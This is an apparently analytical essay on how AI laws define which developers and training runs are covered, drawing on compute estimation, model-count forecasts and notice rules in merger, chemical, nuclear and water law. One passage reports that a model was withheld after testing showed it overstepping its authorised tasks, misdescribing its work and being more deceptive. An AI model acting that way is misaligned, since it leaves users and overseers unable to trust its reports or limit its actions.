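Suppose a company opens on 1 January 2027 with $6 billion from investors and a budget of $100 million a month, all for AI development. On 1 June it starts training a model at 10^24 FLOP a day. Total training compute passes 10^26 FLOP in September and reaches 2 x 10^26 on 17 December. In January 2028, staff begin using the model to design its successor. The company sells nothing. Assume that all the rules are in force, that the FRONTIER Act's first year has passed, and that the bill covers unreleased models.

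SB 53 makes this company a frontier developer when training starts, so it must report critical safety incidents. But it never becomes a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue. It therefore doesn't have to publish a safety framework. It also doesn't have to submit regular summaries of risk from internal use, even though it keeps all its models internal and California wrote that requirement for such models.

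The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same gap. The company passes the spending test on 1 November 2027, after ten months, but fails the revenue test. The outcome could depend on whether bank interest counts as revenue, since the bill does not define "gross revenues". At 4% a year, $6 billion earns about $20 million in the first month and more than $50 million by the end of March. If interest counted, the company would qualify on 1 November and its framework would be due by 30 January 2028. Accountants usually separate interest from sales, so the company would have a good argument that interest does not count.

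Anthropic's proposal would cover the company even with no sales. The company's spending passes $1 billion in early November 2027, about six weeks before training ends. If only complete calendar years count, coverage would begin on 1 January 2028. The company would then have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and engage an outside evaluator. It would not need a system card, because that duty depends on general release.

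The table also shows what would happen if the company opened a paid service on 1 September 2028 and earned $60 million a month.

| Design | Start of coverage if the company never sells anything | Start of coverage if sales begin on 1 September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as a large developer | Never | 1 January 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act, as a large developer | Never, unless interest counts as revenue | 1 October 2028, with the framework due by 30 December |
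| Anthropic's proposal | November 2027 or 1 January 2028 | The same |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | 1 January 2027 | The same |

The Californian date is 16 months after the first sale because the company earns only $240 million in 2028, passes $500 million in September 2029, and doesn't change status until the following January. It would still have to provide the basic transparency report when it opened the service. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause applies earliest, five months before training starts, because the 2027 budget is $1.2 billion.

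The federal revenue condition is hard to justify. The $1 billion spending test already excludes ordinary start-ups, so the condition mainly exempts developers with a lot of money and few customers. The 36-month period is more useful. A company that spent $80 million a month would never reach $1 billion in a year, so neither Anthropic's spending test nor the sample clause would cover it, but its total over the federal period would pass $1 billion in the thirteenth month. Keeping the 36-month period and dropping the revenue condition would bring both kinds of company under the law.

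### Small developers and divided companies

A spending threshold still excludes a small developer with a dangerous model. *More on SB 53* argues that if a model's size and power create the risk, the developer's revenue is irrelevant. California's legislature partly conceded this when it found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. By Heim and Koessler's figure, the computing for a 10^26-operation training run costs $70 million, only a fourteenth of the sample clause's threshold, although a developer also has to pay for staff and failed experiments.

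Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still present distinctive risks even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, so rules for them would remain necessary, though they might not be enough. For other developers, they suggest a separate framework if there are few enough to supervise, and they also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they do not have a very good answer for a world with many such developers, where strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

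That reply justifies starting with the largest companies, as a blueprint by the advocacy group ARI (2026) also does, but it does not justify excluding smaller ones. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act handle this fairly well by requiring incident reports and basic release reports from frontier developers of every size. The federal bill is less adaptable, though, because officials could raise its thresholds but never lower them. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

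A large developer might also divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's common-control tests, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending together, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a few extra words would fix it.

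### The need to define a model anyway

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that rules that single out the most advanced models will typically need to define them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause avoids a compute threshold but still has to describe the kind of model the research is meant to produce. A company with a large budget for self-driving cars could dispute whether its work aims at a wide enough range of tasks.

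They answer that the law would not need to distinguish one model from another, or an old model from a new one. If it required developers to publish a description of how their models should behave, a company could comply with one document for all its public models or a separate one for each, as long as every model had an up-to-date description.

Covering the developer works well for documents that a company can keep current, but less well for tests. An evaluator tests a particular version of a model, and the results may not hold after further training. A law that required testing would still have to specify how much a model can change before the company must test it again. Much the same problem arises when SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a substantial modification.

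## Whether developers know in advance that a system will be covered

A rule about planned training works only if a developer can tell beforehand whether its model will be covered. With a compute threshold, the developer can predict this with little more than multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to make the prediction.

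### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method multiplies the product from the first section (number of chips × peak speed × time) by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

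The other method uses the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those should be counted in the formula.

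Suppose a developer books 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and expects 40% utilisation. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format standard for training. The training run would therefore use 9.3 x 10^25 FLOP, 7% below the American threshold of 10^26. The second method gives the same total for a dense model with 500 billion parameters and 31 trillion training tokens.

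| Utilisation | Compute used in 90 days (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 x 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.3 x 10^25 | No |
| 45% | 1.05 x 10^26 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.4 x 10^26 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at just under 43% utilisation, so a forecast error of three percentage points could change the result. This assumes that the developer trains for a fixed time. If it instead stops after 31 trillion tokens, higher utilisation shortens the run, to about 80 days at 45%, without changing the total compute. But a company that has paid for 90 days may well use the last ten to train on more data, and another 2.4 trillion tokens would take this model over the threshold.

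Using the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit run can cause a larger error. Chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit format, so the estimate would be 1.9 x 10^26 FLOP. The design formula also slightly underestimates the compute needed to train on long documents. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 x 10^25.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference exceeds the 30% error the Commission accepts, and would turn 9.3 x 10^25 into 1.3 x 10^26. The researchers suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here would be 1.1 x 10^26.

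A developer should be able to estimate its compute more accurately than outsiders who rely on published details, because it has its own logs. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use. Existing regimes also rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer near the threshold could therefore choose whichever of the two methods kept its figure below it, unless the law required both.

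### Heim and Koessler's argument from budgets

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that developers can estimate compute early because they have a strong financial reason to do so. Training a leading model often takes tens of thousands of chips, so a company that misjudged the total would also misjudge its budget. An early estimate also helps with safety, since the developer can strengthen its defences against theft before starting a large run.

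Their argument still holds for the main pre-training run, but it does not establish how early a developer knows the total. Erben and colleagues infer, from limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, that developers are typically certain of the total about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They also recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training, when the company decides how much compute to allocate. This is slightly at odds with their estimate, because the notice could be due before the developer is certain.

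Either date is much closer to the start of training than the six-month horizon in the BIS proposal. A company asked in January about a run in June might know that it wanted a large model but not whether training would take 8 x 10^25 or 1.2 x 10^26 operations. The AI Act's two-week deadline fits the evidence better. A provider that became certain one to three weeks before training would have to give notice between a week before the start and a week after it.

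Many developers don't need this much certainty. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP could overestimate the total by a factor of five and still exceed the American threshold. Predicting coverage is mainly a problem for developers close to the threshold, provided everyone agrees on what counts toward the total.

### Compute outside the main run

That agreement has become harder to reach since Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have anticipated this change a year earlier.

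The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the model generates much of its own training data. In AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, choosing a move during training took about 5.4 x 10^13 operations. Learning from that move took only about 10^11, so a count that left out the games would have missed nearly all the compute. If a language model generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, generation adds 20 operations per parameter to the six in the formula. The developer may know this ratio only roughly in advance, and may extend training for as long as the model keeps improving.

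Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, towards the total. Erben and colleagues would generally leave this compute out because a developer can reuse the data for other models. In the 9.3 x 10^25 example, generating 10 trillion tokens with a second model of 500 billion parameters would take 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.03 x 10^26 under the recital's approach. If the developer bought the data from a company that kept its model's size secret, it could not do this calculation.

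Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", can also make the student more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses while training the student, but not the compute originally used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing models in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators take this reduction into account. A student trained with 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP might then be treated as if it had used 1.2 x 10^26. Its developer could predict the first figure from its training plans, but might not know the size of the reduction until it tested the student.

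The uncertainty is just as large when a developer combines existing models. If it builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the total could be 10^26 FLOP if every component counts, or 10^25 if only the largest does. Erben and colleagues favour counting only the largest for practical reasons, but acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The choice of rule affects the total more than any plausible error in estimating utilisation, and a legislature could settle it in one sentence.

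Existing thresholds also miss ability that a model gains after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to the extra compute that helps models like o1 answer questions, and to software that gives models tools and memory. Adding the compute used to answer questions to the training total would make it a better guide to ability, but nobody knows before release how much customers will use the model.

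*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a rule that would be easier to apply in advance. It would keep a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. A developer knows whether it plans that kind of training. But the rule would cover many more models, so it would be better suited to requiring developers to file a short notice than to requiring a demanding test.

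### Why capability thresholds are harder to predict

Training compute helps predict a model's average score across many tests, but according to Erben and colleagues, it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. A law about dangerous capabilities is likely to concern individual tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.

A model's ability to complete long tasks is especially hard to forecast, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a formula that shows why. If a task has r steps and the model completes each with probability q, given that it has completed the earlier ones, it completes the whole task with probability q^r. On a 50-step task, a model that is 95% reliable per step succeeds only 8% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 61% of the time. Smooth improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden gain in the ability to complete the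 task.

Suppose a law covered any model that completed such a task at least half the time. A developer that forecast 98% reliability per step would expect its model to succeed 36% of the time and not be covered. If the true reliability was 99%, the law would cover the model. Developers can forecast reliability per step instead of overall success, but Heim and Koessler caution that finding the right gradual measure is itself complex.

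Training after the main run can also change a model's capabilities with little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original run. A developer that had not yet designed this extra training could not have included its effect in a forecast.

Coverage is also hard to predict under the AI Act's basic test for systemic risk, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. A provider would have to predict its competitors' models as well as its own. Most providers don't have to do this, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold for early notice, even if a capability test later decides which safeguards apply.

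### Models that never reach the market

If planned deployment triggers reporting, developers will sometimes report models that they never finish or release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in September that it would not release the model, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorised tasks and in how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

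If a law had required notice of any release planned within six months, OpenAI would probably have reported a launch that never took place. Despite this error, the report would have correctly told the regulator that the company was developing a powerful model, and the tests that stopped the release found the kind of behaviour a safety regulator would want to know about. Jain also said that OpenAI sets an extremely high standard for models it gives to users, so a model that falls short could still be in use inside the company. A trigger based on planned training would have avoided the error, because OpenAI did train the model.

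A notice about a training run that the developer cancels before it starts is a clearer false alarm. If the notice contains only a compute estimate and a start date, the developer loses a few hours and the regulator can close the file. More is lost if the regulator has already hired testers or the notice has revealed a secret project. Requiring developers to report cancellations would limit the waste.

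### Crossing the threshold without a plan

The opposite error occurs when a model passes the threshold without anyone planning it. The hypothetical developer in the first section made a decision in May that took its run above 10^26 FLOP, but with frequent updates there may be no such decision. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 x 10^25 FLOP and then updates it every month with another 3 x 10^24. The seventh update brings the total to 1.01 x 10^26, though each update was routine and used less than 4% of the original compute.

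Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4%. The monthly updates would never count if a regulator considered each one separately, but if it added them together, the updates would start to count with the fifth and the model would cross the threshold with the seventh.

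A law with a planned trigger therefore also needs a completed trigger, so that a developer must report crossing the threshold even if it hadn't planned to. The AI Act has both. A legislature could also require notice slightly below the threshold, for example at 7 x 10^25 planned FLOP when the main duties start at 10^26. Regulators would then receive more reports about models that never cross the threshold, but fewer models would cross it without warning. That is probably a good trade if the reports are short.

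One of Erben and colleagues' proposals would have the opposite effect. It would generally let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if those operations used less than 20% of the total compute. If a developer could also leave them out of its total, a model trained with 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP could have a reported total below the threshold.

### How many models the thresholds would cover

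The number of models above each threshold affects how much work these errors cause. To forecast that number, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected the compute available for all AI work, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

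The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The figures for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32-64) | 7 (3-11) | 14 (7-25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51-119) | 24 (12-38) | 15 (6-29) |
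| 2027 | 117 (76-201) | 47 (27-81) | 16 (7-31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103-306) | 81 (45-148) | 15 (7-35) |

Based on these medians, about 34 more models would pass 10^26 in 2028 alone, compared with 15 near the frontier. The forecast for 10^25 is especially uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had intervals that ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

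Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. This check offers limited support because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their medians are also likely to be too low, since the database includes only notable models, such as those with high training costs or many users. Because they forecast only released models, their totals would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which a law on planned training could cover.

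Actual counts are broadly consistent with the forecast but too old to test its later years. Kumar and Manning cite about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. An undated count by Epoch AI identifies 33 at or above 10^25. Many developers disclose little about their training, so Epoch AI infers the compute of some models from their test scores, and its counts share some of the forecasts' uncertainty.

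Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is limited evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the main AI-producing regions released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. This does not contradict the forecasts, because developers could release fewer models and still put more compute into each.

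These numbers also give a rough estimate of how many more notices a regulator would receive if it required them below the threshold. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Their method spreads models roughly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, so about eight would lie between 7 x 10^25 and 10^26. A regulator could easily handle eight extra short notices.

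Relative thresholds keep the workload steadier but are harder for a developer to foresee. Suppose a law covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model, which is 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP. A company planning a run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP would be covered when it started. If a competitor released a model trained with 3 x 10^27 FLOP before the run ended, the company's model would no longer be covered. The company might not know about the competitor's model until its release. Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could also time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

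Kumar and Manning describe a version that would fix the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. Major training runs usually last two to four months, so many of them would continue into a period with a different threshold. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the threshold in advance and applying it to every run that starts in the period, however long the run lasts.

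## How other laws define and prove a planned act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never defined the "plans" that companies would have had to report six months ahead, and SB 53 does not specify what proves that a developer "intends to use" a given amount of compute. Lawmakers in other fields have faced the same drafting problem for decades. US law requires companies to give notice before they complete a large merger or make a new chemical. Two arms-control regimes require governments to declare planned facilities and production. A US agency twice tried to regulate farms under water-pollution law for discharges that had not happened, and lost in court both times.

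### Letters of intent under the merger rules

Before 1976, American companies could merge without telling the government. If officials later decided that a merger harmed competition, they faced a long lawsuit, and separating the companies was so hard that reformers compared it to unscrambling an omelet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act now requires the parties to a sufficiently large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually 30 days, before closing.

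The *Transmittal Rules* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, require more than a vague ambition to make a deal. When both sides have agreed to a deal, the filing must include an affidavit that they have signed a contract, an agreement in principle or a letter of intent, and that the company filing intends in good faith to complete the deal. The signed document shows that two companies with opposing interests have settled at least the outline of a deal. It cannot show whether they still intend to complete it, so the rules also require the sworn statement of intent, and someone with actual authority must certify the filing.

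A buyer that has no agreement with the company whose shares it wants cannot show a contract, so it must notify that company in writing and attach a copy of the notice to its affidavit. If it is making a tender offer, an offer made directly to shareholders, it must also have announced its intention publicly. A company would seldom announce an offer it didn't intend to make, because the announcement can move the share price and attract rival bidders.

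Under the rules, an offer to buy "up to 55 percent" of a company is deficient because it does not commit the buyer to reaching any of the notification thresholds. But if the buyer states a firm intention to pass the lowest threshold and adds that it may go on to 50 percent, depending on the market, the agencies treat the filing as notice for the 50 percent threshold.

A notification also expires if the buyer does not reach the threshold it named within one year of the end of the waiting period. After that, the buyer must file and wait again. If officials have asked for more information and the company never fully answers, the notification expires 18 months after officials received the notification. While the review is still open, a company that announces in a securities filing that its agreement has ended automatically withdraws its notification, even if it says it hopes to revive the deal.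 A change of price does not withdraw the notification. In one official example, a bidder raises its offer from $2.00 to $2.25 a share and its notification remains valid.

A company breaches the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act only by closing a deal without first filing and waiting. Two companies can sign a letter of intent, tell nobody and abandon the deal a year later without breaking the law. The evidence of intention that filers must submit mainly protects officials from speculative filings. The fee also discourages such filings, because it starts at $30,000 before annual adjustments and the FTC keeps it if the deal collapses. BIS would have had the harder task of proving that a company had a plan it hadn't reported.

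The agencies investigate few notified deals in depth. The FTC counted 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025. The agencies made in-depth requests for information in 41 cases, about 2.1% of an adjusted total, and took 18 enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*. Some companies try to avoid filing. ComplexDiscovery reports a proposed settlement in which Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech would pay a record $12 million over allegations that they structured a deal to avoid review.

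### A court's limit on the merger form

The FTC recently learned that its clear power to require advance notice does not let it demand any information it wants. In 2024 it adopted a longer form, which it estimated would add an average of 68 hours to the 37 that a filing already took. The National Law Review explained at the time that companies could still file with a letter of intent, but had to include a document with details such as the structure of the transaction and what the buyer would acquire.

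Business groups sued, and a federal court in Texas vacated the rule in February 2026. The statute lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging a proposed deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court read this to mean that the rule's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs, and found that the FTC had not shown that they did. About 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, so nearly all the extra work would have fallen on companies whose deals raised no concern. The FTC also could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented.

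Since 19 March the agencies have been using the old form again, though the FTC accepts the new one from companies that prefer it. The government's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The online regulations still contain a sentence requiring a dated, detailed document with a letter of intent, but it apparently came from the vacated rule, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) does not have it. For now, a signed letter of intent and the affidavit should be enough.

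An AI regulator could face a similar challenge if it required a 60-page filing for every planned training run and almost none led to any action. Developers could easily argue that the form cost more than it was worth. A short first notice, with further questions only about the few runs that need them, would be much easier to defend.

### Evidence of intent to make a chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the chemicals law behind the list of known substances in the first section, has a more detailed test of intention. The chemical rules in the eCFR require anyone who "intends to manufacture" an unlisted substance for commercial purposes to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 calendar days before manufacture begins. Since 2016, the company has also had to wait for the EPA to make a formal decision about the risk, however long that takes.

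Part of the list is confidential, so a company may have to ask the EPA whether its substance is already there. The EPA answers only if the company shows a "bona fide intent" to manufacture, presumably because a competitor could otherwise use such questions to discover trade secrets. The company must supply:

- the exact chemical identity, with an infrared spectrum or similar laboratory data
- a signed statement that it intends to make the substance commercially
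- the year its research began, the kinds of research done so far, and whether it has run any pilot-plant or production-scale trials
- the main intended use
- the address of the site where it would most likely make or process the substance
- the most probable manufacturing process
- the month in which it expects to file the full notice

Together, the answers describe a project on which a company has already spent time and money, and officials can check several of them against laboratory results or a real factory. A company determined to bluff could still invent some of them.

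The rules also treat honest changes differently from concealment. A company must report what it knows or could reasonably find out. If it revises its notice during the 90-day review, the EPA may declare the original incomplete and restart the review, unless the company shows that it could not reasonably have had the new information earlier. If tests were still running when the company filed, it must submit the results within ten days of receiving them and at least five days before the review ends. If the EPA discovers that a company made materially false statements, it can treat the notice as incomplete from the day of filing.

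### Research and test marketing

A company does not have to notify the EPA about a new substance it makes in small quantities solely for research and development, as long as a technically qualified person supervises the work and the company warns those who handle the substance of any health risks it has reason to suspect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* (2023), the company generally loses this exemption if it uses any amount of the substance for a commercial purpose other than research. SB 1047 treated internal use of AI models similarly, since a single use outside training and evaluation triggered its duties.

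Chemicals law also has a category between research and full sale. To apply to test-market a substance, a company must state the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who will receive it, how long the test will last, and how the test differs from both research and full commercial production. The EPA decides within 45 days and can attach restrictions.

This would be a useful approach to access by selected partners, which American AI laws judge by its "primary purpose". A developer could instead declare that 40 companies would use its model for eight weeks, up to a fixed amount of computing. Officials can count companies and weeks much more easily than they can judge purposes. If the developer admitted a 41st company or let the preview run into a ninth week, the exemption would end and the ordinary release duties would apply.

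### The second notice

A company that has notified the EPA must also file a notice of commencement within 30 days of the first day of manufacture. J. J. Keller's *Notice of commencement of manufacture or import* (2023) reproduces the wording of this rule, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets the same deadline. For some chemicals, eCFR's *Notice requirements and procedures* also requires a company to give another 90-day notice before a significant new use.

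The EPA learns from the second notice which of the plans it reviewed were carried out, and many apparently were not. The table draws on the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, which covers the years before Congress amended the law, and its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, which covers the years after. The period in the middle row falls within the period in the first row.

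| Period | Notices before manufacture | Notices of commencement | Commencements per 100 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to June 2016 | 40,151 | 14,206 | 35 |
| Fiscal years 2010 to 2015 | 3,701 | 2,291 | 62 |
| June 2016 to April 2025 | 2,694 | 1,423 | 53 |

These ratios are rough. The two counts do not cover the same chemicals, since a company that started production in 2015 may have given notice in 2012. In addition, 427 cases were still under review in April 2025, and the last row also includes notices about microbes and significant new uses. Even so, a large share of the notified chemicals seem to have entered production only years later or not at all.

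Regulation explains some of this. Before the 2016 amendments, companies withdrew 2,082 notices, about 5% of the total, when the EPA was about to act. Since then they have withdrawn 466 of the 2,267 cases that the EPA counts as completed (about one in five), though not necessarily for regulatory reasons. Ordinary business decisions probably account for many of the others. An AI regulator should expect the same, and without a second notice it would accumulate records of planned training runs without knowing which had taken place.

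Waiting for the EPA's decision has caused manufacturers much more trouble than giving notice. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. Of 19 manufacturers the auditors interviewed, 16 described delays, and some said these had harmed relations with customers or favoured older chemicals over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry. A legislature that adapted the chemical rules for AI could keep the evidence of intention and the second notice without making developers wait for permission.

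### Nuclear safeguards and the decision to build

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It needs a plant's design to plan its inspections. Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements attached to each country's safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for submitting it. Under the original 1976 wording, a government had to send the design at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. A government could therefore lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

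The IAEA's board changed the code in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Under the modified code, a government must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and more detail as the design develops. This change moved the trigger from the expected arrival of nuclear material to a decision that a government might take five or ten years earlier.

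Iran's case shows why this choice matters. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran still applied the original code and had not yet brought in nuclear material, so it argued that it had not been required to declare the plant. It accepted the modified code in February 2003, but in March 2007 it said it was returning to the original because its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a country cannot suspend or change an agreed arrangement on its own.

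In September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. It expected to start operations in 2011. Under the original code, Iran's letter arrived at least nine months before the deadline. Under the modified code, it was about two years late even by Iran's own account, which put the decision to build in the second half of 2007. That date helped Iran's case because it fell after Iran had abandoned the modified code. But the IAEA had information from other governments that design work had begun in 2006, and satellite images showed construction at the site that year.

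The IAEA's legal adviser told its board in 2009 that Iran had acted inconsistently with the detailed arrangements, but that it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement. The agreement requires only that Iran provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA had long accepted that the original code met this requirement. In 2010 the United Nations Security Council demanded that Iran apply the modified code. Iran did so under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped again in February 2021. In June 2025 it announced another enrichment plant, which it said was already built.

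A decision is a more precise trigger than a plan, but the people who make it control most of the evidence of when they made it. Inspectors could challenge the date Iran gave for its decision because tunnelling into a mountain is visible from space. Satellite images can also show a data centre under construction, but not which model a company will train there or how long the training run will last. An AI law would need internal company records, such as budget approvals, and penalties for altering them. It should also put the early trigger in the statute itself, so that a developer could not dismiss it as a technical arrangement.

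### Yearly forecasts under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on routine declarations. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but companies do not make in large commercial quantities. A government must declare any site that produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount of one of these chemicals in any of the past three years, or that "is anticipated" to do so in the next year. The amount is one tonne for most of the ingredients on the schedule.

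This test covers both past and planned activity, so a site that has never handled the chemical comes under the treaty once its operator expects to use enough of it. The government must send a forecast of quantities and periods of activity at least 60 days before the year begins. If a company later plans additional activity, the government must declare it at least five days before it starts. The government must also report what happened within 90 days after the year ends.

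The treaty provides for later checks on the forecast instead of requiring a contract or sworn statement to support it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, can compare each forecast with the following year's report and can inspect the larger Schedule 2 sites at 48 hours' notice. A company that forecasts two tonnes and makes none does not have to file a special correction, because the annual report will show the difference. The BIS proposal, by contrast, would have required repeated confirmations after a cancelled run.

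Outsiders would find it hard to judge how accurate these forecasts are, because governments can keep the details of individual sites confidential and the organisation publishes mostly totals. A government with a secret weapons programme would also leave it out of the annual forecast. The system works best for ordinary factories, which make similar products every year and have no reason to hide them. A developer's training runs are fewer and vary much more in size, so a yearly forecast would soon be out of date. The five-day rule for additions would be more useful to an AI regulator than the yearly calendar.

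### Livestock farms that had not polluted

American courts have twice rejected an agency's attempt to regulate pollution discharges before they happened. The Clean Water Act of 1972 prohibits the "discharge of any pollutant" without a permit, and defines a discharge as an "addition" of a pollutant to navigable waters from a point source. Point sources include pipes, ditches, and large livestock farms, where stored manure can overflow in a storm.

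In 2003 the EPA required all large livestock farms to apply for a permit unless they could show that they had no potential to discharge pollutants into water. The farm industry challenged the rule in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2005), and the federal appeals court in New York struck that requirement down. The court reasoned that Congress had prohibited discharges and authorised permits for them, so a farm that had discharged nothing did not need a permit, however likely it was to discharge later. The judges understood why the EPA wanted to act early but held that Congress had not given it the power to do so.

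The court left open whether the EPA could lawfully presume that each large farm discharges, on the ground that large farms regularly do so. The EPA had not made that argument. Such a presumption would have concerned present facts instead of future ones, and would have required evidence about how farms operate.

The EPA's 2008 rule required a permit application from any farm that discharged or "proposed" to discharge, and a farm proposed to discharge if it was "designed, constructed, operated, or maintained such that a discharge will occur". The EPA was trying to infer a plan from physical evidence, much as the IAEA infers a decision from construction work. But the definition was far from the ordinary meaning of "propose", because it covered farmers who hoped never to discharge anything. The rule also made failing to apply a separate violation.

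In *National Pork Producers Council v. EPA* (2011), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the EPA could require farms that discharge to apply for a permit, but not farms that only "propose" to discharge. Like the 2003 rule, the "propose" wording was defective because it required permits from farms that had not discharged. The court also rejected the penalty for failing to apply, because that is not among the violations that the Clean Water Act lets the EPA punish. The EPA removed the rejected provisions in 2012.

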